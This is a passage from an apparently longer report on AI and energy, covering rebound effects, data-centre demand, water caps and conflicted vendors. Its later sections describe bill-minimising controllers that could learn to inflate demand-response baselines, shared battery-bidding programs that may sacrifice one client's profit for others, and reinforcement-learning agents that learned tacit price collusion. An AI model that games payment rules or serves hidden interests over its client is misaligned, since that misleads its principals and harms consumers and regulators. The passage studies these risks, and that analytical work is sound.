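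In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that using fuel more economically increases total consumption. For that to happen, the rebound, meaning the share of the expected saving lost to increased use, must exceed 100 per cent. Later studies of driving, heating, cooling and lighting usually found much smaller rebounds. Pfeiffer and Lin cite estimates of 5 to 65 per cent from work published between 1999 and 2005. At those rates, a controller expected to save 15 per cent would still save between 5 and 14 per cent.

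These estimates may miss wider effects, since people spend the money they save on other things that take energy to make, and cheaper energy services can speed up economic growth. But it would be wrong to deduct rebound from every result in the building trials, because a field test, unlike an engineering forecast, already includes the occupants' response while it lasted. Smart thermostats also failed to save energy in California, where households overrode their schedules, but this wasn't necessarily rebound, because a thermostat doesn't make a degree of warmth cheaper.

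### Electricity for data centres

Efficiency is improving fastest in AI itself. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year. Yet data centres used 17 per cent more electricity in 2025, and those that focus on AI used 50 per cent more. Global electricity demand grew by 3 per cent, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*.

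In April 2026 the agency forecast that data centres would roughly double their electricity use, from 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030, or from about 1.5 to 3 per cent of the world's electricity. Its *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November, puts the 2030 figure at 1,000 TWh. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) adds that facilities built for AI account for about three-quarters of the increase. *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*, by the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber, cites the *Outlook* as
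 showing that emissions linked to data centres are on course to rise by 70 per cent by 2030.

These figures don't establish a rebound of more than 100 per cent, because we don't know how much electricity data centres would have used if efficiency had not improved. Simple text queries contribute little to the total. The IEA calculates that if they replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year. Newer uses, such as generating video or running agents on long tasks, can need hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request. Some of these would have been too expensive at the old efficiency, so cheaper computing contributed to the growth. Others became popular because the models improved, and investment in data centres has also surged.

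Better cooling can't offset growth on this scale. In the earlier example, a 15 per cent cut in overhead reduced a data centre's total electricity use by 1.4 per cent. At 17 per cent growth a year, the industry's electricity use rises by that percentage in about a month.

A data centre that already uses all the power its grid connection can supply may not use less electricity when it becomes more efficient. Suppose the connection supplies 110 megawatts (MW), of which 100 go to computers and 10 to overhead. If software cuts the overhead by 15 per cent, the operator can use the saving to run 101.4 MW of computers and still draw 110 MW.

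AI could save more energy elsewhere than data centres consume. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save over 13 exajoules (EJ) a year by 2035, equal to 3 per cent of the world's final energy consumption. That is about 3,600 TWh, roughly seven times the expected increase in data-centre electricity use between 2025 and 2030. But the savings depend on removing barriers to adoption and would come five years later, while much of the growth in data centres is already under way. The two totals are also not directly comparable, because the savings include fuel as well as electricity.

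In the same analysis, the IEA estimates that economic growth caused by AI could raise energy demand in 2035 by 1 to 4 per cent, about as much as the possible saving. It expects the increase to be small relative to the growth, because most of the growth would be in services in rich countries, where extra activity takes less energy. It also finds that energy policy and technology affect demand much more than this growth does.

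*The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) lists rebound among the mechanisms by which AI could amplify environmental damage. Its evidence comes from a literature review and six interviews, which support the mechanism but do not show how large the effect is.

### Caps, meters and water accounts

A cap can stop total use from rising, but its effect depends on whether it limits withdrawal or consumption. Suppose an authority caps the farm in the first example at its old withdrawal of 100 units. After the upgrade to 85 per cent efficiency, the farmer could still withdraw 100 units and consume 85 of them, leaving the river 25 units worse off while staying within the cap. If the authority caps consumption at 60 units, the farmer can withdraw no more than 71, and the river is no worse off than before the upgrade.

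Grafton and colleagues note that water rights in the European Union and the western United States have been defined by net extraction, which requires calculating the return flow. Australia defines them by gross extraction. They consider Australia's efforts to recover water for the environment neither sufficient nor cost-effective.

Consumption is harder to measure than withdrawal. A meter on a pump records what the farm takes, but no meter records what evaporates from a field. Authorities have to estimate it, and satellite data are making this cheaper over large areas. A water account then sets the estimates against everything else that enters and leaves the basin:

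change in storage = rain and transfers in − crop use − other evaporation − return flows − water lost to the sea or salty aquifers.

A water account counts return flows as they leave the fields and has to follow them to whoever uses them next. If an efficiency programme raises the crops' water use, another term must change by the same amount, and the account shows which one. According to Grafton and colleagues, several billion dollars went to canal lining, drip irrigation and similar projects in Spain, Morocco and Australia's Murray–Darling Basin without proper accounts of this kind. The first reform they propose is accounting, and the next is to reduce extraction by capping withdrawals or the irrigated area.

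Kansas later adopted such limits in some places through Local Enhanced Management Areas, which impose coordinated, mandatory reductions in groundwater extraction (Lindamood and Sampson, 2026). One in Sheridan County forced farmers to cut irrigation by 20 per cent. The groundwater district hoped to persuade other farmers with evidence that people like them had made more money while pumping less, and offered them $1,000 to try new technology (Iowa Public Radio, 2021). This evidence suggests that many farmers could adapt to the cap, but it doesn't show that the cap made them richer, because profits also depend on crop prices and the weather.

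Retiring irrigated land also reduces water use. A study quoted by Harp of Kansas State University found that each acre retired under one programme saved about 1.28 acre-feet a year. It found no evidence that farmers had pumped more to qualify.

Hu and colleagues propose adjusting the costs of water, crops and land as efficiency changes. In the formula, consumption stays constant if the price of withdrawn water rises in proportion to η, so the price would have to rise by 42 per cent if efficiency increased from 0.60 to 0.85. Useful water would then be no cheaper for farmers, who would have less reason to buy the equipment. An authority would also need to know the elasticity to cut consumption by a given amount through pricing, but not to set a cap.

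With a cap on consumption, farmers can benefit from efficient equipment while the river gains water. This example uses the same typical figures for surface and drip irrigation as before. A farm that withdraws 100 units for surface irrigation consumes 70, of which the crop gets 50. The authority now caps consumption at 63.

| | Withdrawal | Total consumption | Water to the crop |
|---|---|---|---|
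| Surface irrigation, no cap | 100 | 70 | 50 |
| Surface irrigation, capped | 90 | 63 | 45 |
| Drip irrigation, capped | 66 | 63 | 60 |
| Drip irrigation, old withdrawal | 100 | 95 | 90 |

Drip irrigation with the cap on consumption gives the crop a fifth more water than it originally got and leaves 7 more units in the basin. Without the cap, a farmer who switched to drip but kept withdrawing 100 units would leave 25 fewer units in the basin.

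Without a cap, irrigation software set to maximise profit will likewise use any extra water that is worth more to the farm than it costs. If the farmer enters the cap as a hard constraint, the software must find the most profitable way to use 63 units, for instance by watering when less will evaporate or saving water for the weeks when the crop needs it most. A better forecast then raises the farmer's income without raising consumption, and a lower cap becomes easier to accept. The authority still has to enforce the cap on every farm, because a neighbour drawing on the same aquifer could pump whatever this one leaves.

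## Operators and vendors paid for the wrong thing

In the river example, farmer B gained 60 by overstating what water was worth to him, because the authority had to rely on his word. Companies that own, choose or tune AI systems can have a similar advantage over farmers, electricity customers and regulators, because they know more about the systems. Some of these companies earn more when a system does something that the people who depend on it wouldn't choose.

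### Farm advice from a company that sells the product

In 2013 Monsanto, a large seed company, bought the farm-data business Climate Corporation. Bayer, which sells seed and pesticides, acquired both when it took over Monsanto in 2018. A company like this can offer farmers software cheaply because it also earns money selling them seed and pesticides, so it gains if the software recommends more of its products.

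Suppose a program estimates the chance that a fungus will attack a wheat field. Spraying costs the farmer $40 a hectare and prevents a loss of $200 if the fungus comes, so spraying pays on average when the chance is above 20 per cent. The seller earns $12 on every hectare sprayed, whether or not the fungus comes. If the program recommends spraying whenever the chance is above 10 per cent, a farmer with a 15 per cent risk spends $40 to avoid an average loss of $30, and the seller still earns $12.

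The program's disease forecasts could be perfectly accurate, and an auditor who checked only the forecasts would find nothing wrong, because the bias is in the threshold. Engineers who try several versions of the program and keep the one with the highest sales will tend to end up with a low threshold, even if nobody intends it. One protection is to show farmers the 15 per cent and let them decide, as India's monsoon messages did.

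Such a bias is hard to detect from the recommendations alone. An adviser with nothing to sell might also be too cautious, because farmers notice a lost crop much more readily than a needless spray. Poor advice can also come from unsuitable training data. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Sustainability risks and allocative harms* warns that a system trained on large industrial farms may give flawed advice on a small one. Seller ownership is evidence of an incentive, but it doesn't show that the software has harmed anyone. Researchers could test this by giving seller-owned and independent programs the same fields and comparing their recommendations.

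The usual remedy is to separate advice from sales. France tried this with human advisers when its Egalim law led to a rule separating pesticide sales from advice. Potier and Travert (2023) reviewed the rule for the National Assembly in *Bilan de la séparation des activités de vente et de conseil*. In *Amendement no CD391*, de Pélichy, Taupiac and colleagues (2025) complained that organisations which used to advise farmers had given up advice to focus on sales, leaving farmers with nobody to help them use the products. Agra's *Séparation vente-conseil* reports that the government had already ordered an inspection in response to the "failure" of the separation, while keeping its goal of halving pesticide use and risks by 2030.

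A law of 11 August 2025 ended the separation between selling and advice, according to the Ministère de l'Agriculture. Cooperatives and traders can advise again, but manufacturers still can't, as Boerenbusiness' *Frankrijk versoepelt beleid rond gewasbescherming* explains. Much of the conflict of interest remains, because a trader also earns money on each sale. One objection, made in a bill in the French Sénat, is that the law again mixes selling with technical advice.

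The French experience suggests that sales revenue had been funding the advice. Independent farm software would have the same problem, because either farmers would have to pay its full cost or a government would have to fund it.

### Utilities that earn more by building

In much of the United States, regulators let an electric utility charge enough to cover its costs and earn a return on the capital it invests. *Unlocking Transmission Efficiency through Grid Enhancement Solutions* (Arent, Heath and Kaufman, 2026) puts this return at about 9 to 11 per cent a year. Utilities earn nothing comparable on software that lets existing lines carry more power.

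The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson analysed the problem in 1962. Let K be the capital a utility has invested, s the return the regulator allows on it, and r the return that investors require. The utility's profit beyond the cost of its capital is then

(s − r) × K.

If s is above r, the utility can raise this profit by investing more. In Averch and Johnson's model, a profit-maximising company chooses between capital and labour as if capital cost only

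r − λ(s − r)/(1 − λ),

where λ, a number between 0 and 1, is the extra profit the company would make if the regulator allowed it one more dollar of earnings. Since this is less than r, the company uses more capital than the cheapest way of producing the same output would need.

Suppose a utility can relieve a bottleneck with a $100 million line that lasts 40 years or with software that costs $2 million a year. The regulator allows a 10 per cent return on the line, while investors require 8 per cent. The utility recovers the software's cost from customers but earns no profit on it.

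| First year | New line | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Customers pay | $12.5 million | $2 million |
| Utility's profit beyond its cost of capital | $2 million | $0 |

The $12.5 million that customers would pay is the 10 per cent return plus a fortieth of the line's cost. With the software, customers would save $10.5 million and the utility's owners would lose $2 million.

Utilities have a lot at stake in the allowed return. Utility Dive reports that lowering it by one percentage point would cut the after-tax earnings of Eversource, a New England utility, by about $70 million. But congestion costs utilities little. Arent and colleagues estimate that it costs $5 billion to $20 billion a year nationwide, and generators and consumers bear most of that.

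Some utilities have adopted the technology anyway. PPL Electric Utilities in Pennsylvania adjusts its line limits to the weather and reports saving more than $50 million in congestion costs. A software developer claims that a single change to how lines were connected saved over $57 million in the Midwest. Both figures come from the companies themselves, and Arent and colleagues say few independent evaluations exist.

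They list other reasons for slow adoption. Engineers worry about blackouts, planning staff have little time to assess new tools, and utilities don't share the data that vendors need to show what their software could do. So the profit rule probably explains only part of the delay. The research group AII finds that allowed returns have fallen over the past two decades and don't appear to push up bills. But in Averch and Johnson's model the incentive depends on the gap between the allowed return and the cost of capital, and that gap can persist while both fall.

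In this case the AI itself does no damage. Customers lose if a utility leaves useful software unused, and the size of that loss is unknown.

One remedy is to pay utilities for results. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate power lines and wholesale electricity markets, has set up a task force on such technologies. According to Utility Dive, FERC may not require utilities to use them, though it can direct utilities to analyse them. Senator Angus King told FERC's commissioners that owners have an incentive to "gold plate" the grid, and suggested letting them keep part of what they save. The *SURGE Act of 2026*, a bill introduced in Congress in February, would do this. Utilities could keep 10 to 60 per cent of verified savings for two to five years, according to PolicyRisk's *SURGE Act of 2026*.

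That may not be enough. In the example, 30 per cent of the savings for five years would give the utility $15 million, worth $12 million today at an interest rate of 8 per cent. The profit from the line, spread over 40 years, is worth about $17.5 million today. The utility would have to keep roughly 45 per cent of the savings to prefer the software.

Somebody also has to estimate the savings. If the regulator compares the software with a power line that nobody built, it needs to know what that line would have cost, and the utility has the best information. The utility earns more for avoiding the line if it makes the line look more expensive.

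### Payments for electricity that nobody saved

Grid operators also pay customers to use less electricity at busy times, which is called demand response. They measure the reduction against a baseline, usually the customer's own use on earlier days. A customer can profit from an error in the baseline and may be able to create one, whereas researchers who tested heating controllers made their baseline errors in good faith.

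Suppose a household's baseline is its average use over five days. It uses 4 kilowatt-hours (kWh) more than normal on each of those days, and the extra electricity costs $3 at $0.15 per kWh. It then returns to normal use during three events that each pay $1 for every kWh below the baseline. The operator measures a 4 kWh reduction each time and pays $12 in total, so the household makes $9 without cutting its normal use.

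| What the household does | Change in electricity cost | Event payments | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses 4 kWh more on baseline days, normal in events | +$3.00 | $12.00 | $9.00 |
| Normal on baseline days, uses 4 kWh less in events | −$1.80 | $12.00 | $13.80 |
| Both | +$1.20 | $24.00 | $22.80 |

A household earns more from a real reduction than from inflating its baseline alone, but it has to give something up, such as cooling on a hot afternoon. If the household has set a firm temperature limit that rules this out, it can earn the payments only by inflating the baseline. A household that is willing to cut its use still earns $9 more by inflating the baseline first.

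Now suppose software runs the household's equipment and its only objective is to minimise the bill. One extra kWh on a baseline day costs $0.15. It also raises the five-day average by 0.2 kWh, which adds $0.20 to the payment for each event, or $0.60 over three events. The effective price of electricity on a baseline day is therefore

$0.15 − $0.60 = −$0.45 per kWh.

A program that minimises the bill will use more electricity whenever the price is negative, even without any information about what a baseline is for or any intent to cheat. Running the air conditioner harder on those five days is the same kind of decision as cooling a house before the price rises, which is a legitimate way to save money.

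Whether the program finds the trick depends on how far ahead it plans. A model predictive controller that plans 24 hours ahead, like the one in the heat-pump study, wouldn't account for an event next week. A reinforcement learning system trained on whole seasons could find the trick, because heavy use in the first week would increase its later reward. Programmers can prevent this by treating the baseline in the objective as a fixed number that the program's actions can't change. But a vendor who does this will offer customers smaller earnings than a rival whose program can still use the trick.

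The evidence that people respond to this incentive comes from companies that acted without AI. FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013) describes how Lincoln Paper and Tissue, a mill in Maine, joined New England's demand-response programme in 2007. The mill normally bought about 16 MW from the grid and generated the rest of its power itself. On its five baseline days, it turned down its own generator during programme hours and bought about 19 MW instead, which cost it around $10,000 extra. After those days, it went back to its normal mix of generated and purchased power.

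Averaging in new days would ordinarily have corrected the baseline within weeks, but the programme's rules excluded any day on which the operator accepted the customer's offer. Lincoln offered reductions nearly every working day at the minimum price of $50 per megawatt-hour, so the operator almost always accepted and the high baseline largely remained. Over about six months, the operator paid $445,901 for reductions that FERC found never happened. Lincoln received 85 per cent of this, and the company that had enrolled it kept the rest.

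Lincoln argued that nobody had told it how to set a baseline, that no rule forbade what it did, and that its generator was too unreliable to count as part of normal operations. FERC rejected these arguments and imposed a $5 million penalty. The grid operator closed much of the loophole by raising the minimum offer to $121, so it would accept fewer offers and the baselines would adjust more often.

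A second Maine mill, Rumford Paper, agreed to a $10 million penalty and repaid $2.8 million without admitting or denying the allegations, according to Akin Gump's *FERC Orders Civil Penalties and Disgorgement for Manipulation*. FERC found that a consulting firm had devised the scheme, and the firm earned money through Rumford's payments, according to a companion order (FERC, 2013). A software vendor that takes a share of its customers' demand-response income has the same incentive as that consultant.

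Troutman Energy Report describes a Maryland case in which the demand-response company Enerwise allegedly told a stadium authority to raise its electricity use before a grid emergency. Enerwise settled for $780,000 and gave up $20,726 in profits. More recently, Voltus agreed to pay a $10.9 million penalty and return $7.1 million over allegations that it had registered overstated reductions and customers who had never signed up, Utility Dive reports.

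FERC's rule against market manipulation requires proof of intent, or of a similar state of mind. In Lincoln's case, FERC relied on testimony and on messages in which the mill checked that accepted offers would freeze its baseline. If a program had learned the same behaviour, there might have been no such messages. Investigators would then have to show that someone noticed the pattern and let it continue. The same difficulty arises when rival firms share bidding software.

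A better design would pay customers by comparing their use with that of a control group instead of with their own past use. The operator could randomly choose which households to call on for each event and use the others as the control group, much as researchers did in the Californian thermostat experiment. Households would then gain nothing by inflating their earlier use.

This works only with large groups. Suppose use during an event varies between households with a standard deviation of 4 kWh, and the true saving is 1 kWh each. With 1,000 households in each group, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 0.35 kWh, which is accurate enough to base payments on. With 50 in each group, it is about 1.6 kWh, which is larger than the saving itself. Large sites such as paper mills would still need individual baselines because there are too few similar sites to compare them with. A company that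 runs the equipment in both groups could also exaggerate the saving by raising the control group's use during events.

Operators can stop paying for energy reductions that are hard to verify, but honest sellers then lose their income along with dishonest ones. Developments Today's *FERC escalates a major market enforcement case* reports that FERC ordered American Efficient, which sold claimed energy savings to grid operators, to pay a penalty of about $722 million and return about $410 million. Mondaq's *What Regulators Can't See* reports that some operators have since turned away from energy efficiency in the markets that reserve future supply, and warns that this will make it harder for them to meet rising demand.

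### AI sold to oil and gas producers

Software that helps an oil company produce more oil serves its buyer well, but burning that oil releases carbon dioxide (CO₂), which harms people outside the contract (an externality). KALW's *New report says data centers aren't AI's biggest climate problem* (2026) reports that Google, Amazon and Microsoft all have big contracts to make custom AI and cloud tools for the oil industry. Neither the seller nor the buyer loses money when emissions rise, unless a government puts a price on them.

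Oil companies tell investors that the tools work. The Lens' *AI was supposed to cut emissions* (2026) reports that an Equinor executive said reprocessing old seismic data from the Norwegian seabed had led to 27 discoveries and that AI was "key". Freudenstein's *The truth behind AI's climate claims* puts these discoveries at up to four billion barrels. Equinor was also using new seismic technology, so it is unclear how many of the discoveries it would have made without AI. Goldman Sachs estimates that AI could cut the cost of drilling new US wells by roughly 30 per cent and raise recoverable oil reserves by 8 to 20 per cent, according to IET's *AI could drive more fossil fuel emissions than it avoids*.

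In 2026 Will Alpine, Holly Alpine and two colleagues published an estimate of AI's effect on emissions in *npj Climate Action*. They used data and forecasts to estimate how much AI raises productivity in fossil fuels and renewable energy, then entered these gains in a model of the world economy. According to Inside Climate News' *AI Applications for Oil and Gas Companies Worsen Climate Pollution*, AI raised emissions by 0.47 to 1.8 billion tonnes of CO₂ a year, equal to 1.2 to 4.8 per cent of energy-related emissions in 2024. To keep emissions flat, AI would have to improve renewable energy four to five times as much as it improves oil and gas. Axios' *AI could help unlock more oil — and emissions* (2026) reports that, across 64 scenarios, emissions fell only when AI brought no gain in fossil-fuel productivity.

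These results come from a model, and nobody has measured the extra emissions. They depend on the assumed productivity gains, which will be too high if companies and consultants have exaggerated them. The model also leaves out any breakthroughs in clean technology that AI might bring. Both Alpines used to work at Microsoft and now campaign against such sales, though the paper passed peer review and another author is an economist at Purdue University.

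The industry replies that better technology also makes production cleaner, for instance by finding leaks and reducing waste. The American Petroleum Institute told Axios that US producers are supplying more energy while cutting emissions. Microsoft told Inside Climate News that technology plays a critical role in decarbonisation and that progress must balance present energy needs with future innovation. Neither statement gives a figure for the emissions that AI avoids. *Artificial intelligence may accelerate oil extraction, but also increase emissions* points out that the study's model doesn't include methane, the main gas that leaks from wells and pipes, so the study can't settle the matter either.

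The reply could be right in some cases. Suppose an oil field causes 120 units of emissions, 100 from burning its oil and 20 from producing it. AI raises output by 10 per cent and cuts production emissions per barrel by 25 per cent. Total emissions rise to 126.5 units (110 from burning and 16.5 from production), although emissions per barrel fall by about 4 per cent.

The effect on global emissions depends on how much of the new oil replaces oil from elsewhere. If none does, emissions rise by 6.5 units. If two-thirds of it replaces oil produced in the old way, other fields emit 8 units less and the global total falls by 1.5 units. In this example, AI reduces global emissions if more than about 54 per cent of the new oil replaces other oil. A company that reports only its emissions per barrel would show an improvement in every case.

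Will Alpine wants to start with transparency about the effects. If sellers disclosed which producers they serve and what the tools do, researchers could replace some assumptions with data. But it would still be hard to tell how many barrels came from a particular program, and disclosure wouldn't change what the seller or the producer earns. The climate journalist Emily Atkin suggests restricting these contracts, which would leave other uses of AI unaffected. If Microsoft stopped selling, though, producers could turn to oilfield-service companies such as SLB and Halliburton, which already use AI to guide drilling.

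A carbon price would apply to every producer, no matter who supplied the software. In the Alpines' model, a carbon fee reduced the extra emissions but didn't eliminate them as long as AI kept making fossil fuels cheaper to produce.

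## Rival firms that use the same or similar bidding software

Competing battery owners may get their bidding software from the same supplier. In the National Electricity Market, which covers eastern and southern Australia, Tesla's Autobidder and Fluence's Mosaic run about two-thirds of the large-battery capacity whose software supplier is publicly known. Eschenbaum (2026), in *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition*, presents evidence that these programs sometimes hold back one customer's battery in a way that protects the profits of the supplier's other customers. This can happen without the owners agreeing to it or knowing about it.

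### How an electricity auction sets the price

Suppose a region needs 900 MW. Wind and solar farms offer 400 MW at $0 per MWh, coal plants 300 MW at $60, gas plants 150 MW at $150 and batteries 100 MW at $300. The market operator accepts the cheapest offers first, so it takes everything except half of the battery capacity. In a uniform-price auction, all accepted sellers get the price of the last accepted offer, so even the wind and solar farms earn $300 per MWh.

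A small seller does best by offering at its true cost, because asking for more would hardly change the price and could lose it a profitable sale. A large seller can gain by withholding, which means offering less output than it could profitably sell at the current price. Withholding raises the price it receives for everything it still sells.

A gas plant's true cost is mostly fuel, while a battery's is mostly the revenue from later sales that its owner gives up by selling now. Suppose one more MWh in store is worth $207 in later sales. The battery loses a tenth of its energy when it discharges, so delivering 1 MWh now uses stored energy worth $207 / 0.9 = $230. Adding $10 of wear brings the true cost to $240, and the owner should wait if the price is below that.

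This cost changes with the battery's charge. Eschenbaum estimates that between 3 and 10 pm it was typically $38 per MWh for a well-charged battery in a region with plenty of stored energy, and up to $163 for a battery that was low on charge. (His figures are in Australian dollars.)

The Australian operator runs an auction every five minutes in each region. Owners divide their capacity among up to ten price bands. They must set the band prices by 12.30 pm the day before, but they can move capacity between bands until shortly before each auction if they give a brief, specific and verifiable reason. An owner might put capacity in a band far above the market price either to push up the price or because it makes sense to save energy for later, so a high offer alone doesn't show the owner's motive.

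### Market power, tacit collusion and shared software

In a hypothetical hour, two firms sell energy from their batteries. Owner A is selling 50 MWh, and its stored energy is worth $240 per MWh. It could sell 50 MWh more, but that would cut the price from $300 to $280. Owner B is selling 100 MWh.

| | A holds back | A sells 50 MWh more | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per MWh | $300 | $280 | −$20 |
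| A's revenue | $15,000 | $28,000 | +$13,000 |
| Value of the energy A uses | $12,000 | $24,000 | +$12,000 |
| A's profit | $3,000 | $4,000 | +$1,000 |
| B's revenue | $30,000 | $28,000 | −$2,000 |

If A cares only about its own profit this hour, it sells more. There are three main reasons why it might hold back instead.

- **Ordinary market power.** If A were already selling 150 MWh, the lower price would cost it $3,000 on those sales, and the extra sales would earn only $2,000. A would then hold back for its own benefit, whatever B did.
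- **Tacit collusion.** Rivals can keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement. If A expects B to respond by selling more for the next ten days, costing A $200 a day, then the $1,000 gain isn't worth it.
- **Coordination through a shared supplier.** The program that bids for A may also take account of B's profit. If it gives B's profit a weight of λ, it sells more only when 1,000 − 2,000λ is positive, so it holds back if λ is above 0.5. At λ = 1, it bids as if A and B were one company.

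A and B don't need to watch or threaten each other if they share a program. A loses $1,000 in this hour but may gain on another day, when the program holds back B's battery. If the program usually holds back A's battery, A would be better off with different software, and the program is another example of an agent that does not fully serve its client.

Buyers lose far more than the two owners gain. If the region uses 2,000 MWh in that hour, A's restraint costs buyers $40,000, while A and B together gain $1,000. Most of the difference goes to other sellers, who also get the higher price.

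Shared software can also make rivals' bids move together when it bids in each owner's individual interest. If it forecasts a shortage at 7 pm, it will raise the offers of all its customers in the region, because their stored energy has become more valuable. Eschenbaum shows in a simple model that this can harm consumers too. When fewer companies supply the forecasts, prices follow those forecasts more closely, so prices vary more around the same average. Suppose buyers use 100 MWh in a quiet hour and 200 MWh in a busy one. At a steady $100 per MWh, they pay $30,000. If the price is $80 in the quiet hour and $120 in the busy one, the average price is the same, but they pay $32,000.

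Similar bids are therefore weak evidence of coordination. A better test is whether a battery passed up sales that would have increased its owner's profit.

### Testing the bids of Australian batteries

Eschenbaum collected the bids, prices and output of 52 batteries from April 2025 to February 2026. The market operator doesn't record which software a battery uses, so he worked it out from company filings, owners' statements and the equipment on site. He matched 42 batteries to 11 software suppliers, including 14 to Tesla and 10 to Fluence. Half of the Tesla matches rest on indirect evidence, typically that the owner had bought Tesla batteries, which usually come with Tesla's software.

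He then estimated what stored energy was worth to each battery at each moment. The calculation works backwards from 10 pm, using the rule

value of the charge now = the highest achievable (profit now + expected value of the charge left in five minutes).

The expectation is based on market conditions over the previous 90 days. These values make it possible to estimate whether an owner would have done better to sell more energy or to save it.

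Next he altered the bids and cleared the market again, using an open-source copy of the operator's program. On the original bids, the copy's prices typically differed from the official ones by 5 cents per MWh. He looked at auctions between 4 and 10 pm, when batteries have the most influence on the price. In each test he took 10, 25 or 50 per cent of the capacity a battery had offered just above the market price and lowered its offer to that price, leaving all other bids unchanged. He could then see what the battery's owner would have gained or lost, and how the change would have affected the supplier's other customers.

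The final sample has 46,677 such changes to energy bids. For each possible λ between 0 and 1, Eschenbaum calculated a weighted average of

[max(owner's gain + λ × effect on the supplier's other customers, 0)]²

and chose the λ that made it smallest. In the invented example, the owner's gain is 1,000 and the effect on the other customer is −2,000. That case adds 1,000,000 to the sum at λ = 0, 250,000 at λ = 0.25, and nothing at 0.5 or above. A lower total means that the chosen weight explains more of the sales that owners passed up.

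The result depends on the supplier's share of near-margin capacity, the battery capacity offered within one price band of the market price. When that share was between roughly 30 and 70 per cent, the estimate of λ was at least 0.75 for both suppliers and usually exactly 1. Below 30 per cent, taking account of other customers' profits explained almost nothing. Above 70 per cent, a single owner usually held most of the supplier's capacity, so there were too few cases to test.

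An estimate of 1 for λ is less informative than it looks. When one battery sells more, the price falls and other sellers nearly always lose, so a higher λ nearly always explains more of the restraint. The test also doesn't check whether a battery should have sold less. It can therefore show that a λ of 0 is too low, but rarely that a λ of 1 is too high. The case for coordination depends more on four further checks.

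- Eschenbaum replaced the supplier's other customers with placebo groups of batteries that used different software. He matched each group to the real one by number and capacity, so a fall in price would cost it about as much. None of 500 placebo groups explained the restraint as well as the real customers did.
- The effect was strongest in bids that the software revised within 15 minutes of the auction, and it disappeared in bids made more than an hour ahead. If the missed profits were visible only in hindsight, the early bids should have shown the strongest effect.
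- When he estimated the weight an owner puts on its own other batteries, he got about 1, as he should if the method works.
- He calculated how large a hidden cost, such as extra wear, would have to be to explain the restraint instead. For Tesla it would have to be $16 or $59 per MWh in two ranges of market share, and no cost was large enough in the other two. For Fluence, $8 to $28 would do.

The hidden-cost check is less convincing for Fluence. Eschenbaum's estimates of the value of stored energy shift by up to $11 per MWh when he changes the calculation's settings. A hidden cost of $8 is within that margin, although he concludes that the required cost exceeds the margin in every range.

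The 30 per cent threshold also needs careful interpretation, because if a supplier has few other batteries near the market price, extra sales by one of them cost the others little. Even a program with λ = 1 would rarely hold back sales in that case. Eschenbaum says his sample below 30 per cent is large enough to detect an effect of the size he finds above it, but a smaller effect could go unnoticed. He gives a similar reason for finding no coordination in the market for services that stabilise the grid's frequency, where the altered bids would have changed other customers' profits by less than $5 in total, compared with $559,000 for energy.

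### What the restraint cost consumers

Eschenbaum estimated the cost by taking the change that would have been best for each battery's owner, calculating how much it would have lowered the price, and multiplying that by the region's demand. The typical fall was $1.28 per MWh, and the average was $2.70. The estimated cost over a year is about $5.5 million, which is small for a market that serves most of Australia's population. He attributes $3.1 million of it to Tesla's software and $2.4 million to Fluence's.

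Eschenbaum considers the estimate conservative because he changed only one battery's bid at a time and batteries are spreading quickly. He also left out six days of sustained extreme prices. But the estimate could also be too high. He held rivals' offers fixed, although rivals might respond to lower prices by raising them. He also added up the price falls from separate five-minute auctions, but a battery that sells more at 6 pm has less left to sell at 8 pm, which could raise the later price.

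This is one working paper by one author, covering eleven months. He sees the bids but not the code, so he can't say whether a programmer chose to protect other customers, the programs learned to do so, or some other feature of the software has the same effect. The placebo result makes an innocent explanation harder to find. The study gives a regulator good reason to examine the programs, but it is a weak basis for concluding that either company broke the law.

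### Public data that helps batteries and may help them coordinate

In July 2025 the market operator began publishing how much energy the batteries in each region had held in the last five minutes, and how much each battery had held the day before. Owners could better judge whether a shortage was coming and whether to save energy for it.

Battery bidding seems to have improved after the reform. In a separate random sample, Eschenbaum checked how often an owner could have gained more than $1 by moving energy offers between price bands. This was possible in 21.7 per cent of tested cases before the reform and 8.8 per cent after it. For gains above $100, the share fell from 13 to 0.9 per cent. The earlier period covers only three months, so the season or the growth of the battery fleet may explain part of the improvement.

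Batteries in the same region with the same software supplier also revised their bids at more similar times, with the correlation in timing rising from 0.22 to 0.35. The correlation stayed at about 0.04 for batteries in the same region with different suppliers. Better information may therefore have made storage more efficient and made it easier to coordinate bids through shared software. Both effects would probably weaken if the operator delayed the data.

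### Programs that learn not to compete

Programs from different suppliers might also learn to keep prices high. In the best-known experiment on this, reported in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello had simple reinforcement learning programs set prices in a simulated market, where each could see the other's previous price. The programs learned to charge more than the competitive price, although they couldn't communicate and nobody had told them to collude. When the researchers forced one to cut its price, the other cut its own, and both gradually returned to the high price.

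In *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026) looked for similar behaviour among four simulated power generators on a small grid, each with its own bidding program. Each program chose how steeply its generator's offers rose with output. After each auction it received data on its own sales and profit and on prices across the grid, but not on its rivals' bids. The researchers trained the programs for 100,000 auctions in each of 18 markets, which differed in demand, the generators' costs and whether the power lines had limits.

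Line limits led to much higher prices relative to the competitive level. That could be ordinary market power, since a generator behind a congested line has fewer rivals. The researchers therefore picked three of the most suspicious markets, all with line limits, and ran three tests for tacit collusion:

- **Punishment.** They forced one generator to maximise its immediate profit. Collusion would lead the others to lower their bids for a while and then raise them again.
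- **Short memory.** They retrained the programs with very little memory and almost no weight on future profits, which should make collusion harder to learn.
- **Temptation.** They let each generator in turn switch to its most profitable bid. Under collusion, the first to switch would gain at once, but profits would end up lower as the others followed.

| Simulated market | Punishment | Short memory | Temptation |
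|---|---|---|---|
| Low demand, large cost differences | Consistent with collusion | Consistent | Consistent |
| Low demand, medium cost differences | Consistent, though one generator hardly reacted | Consistent | Consistent |
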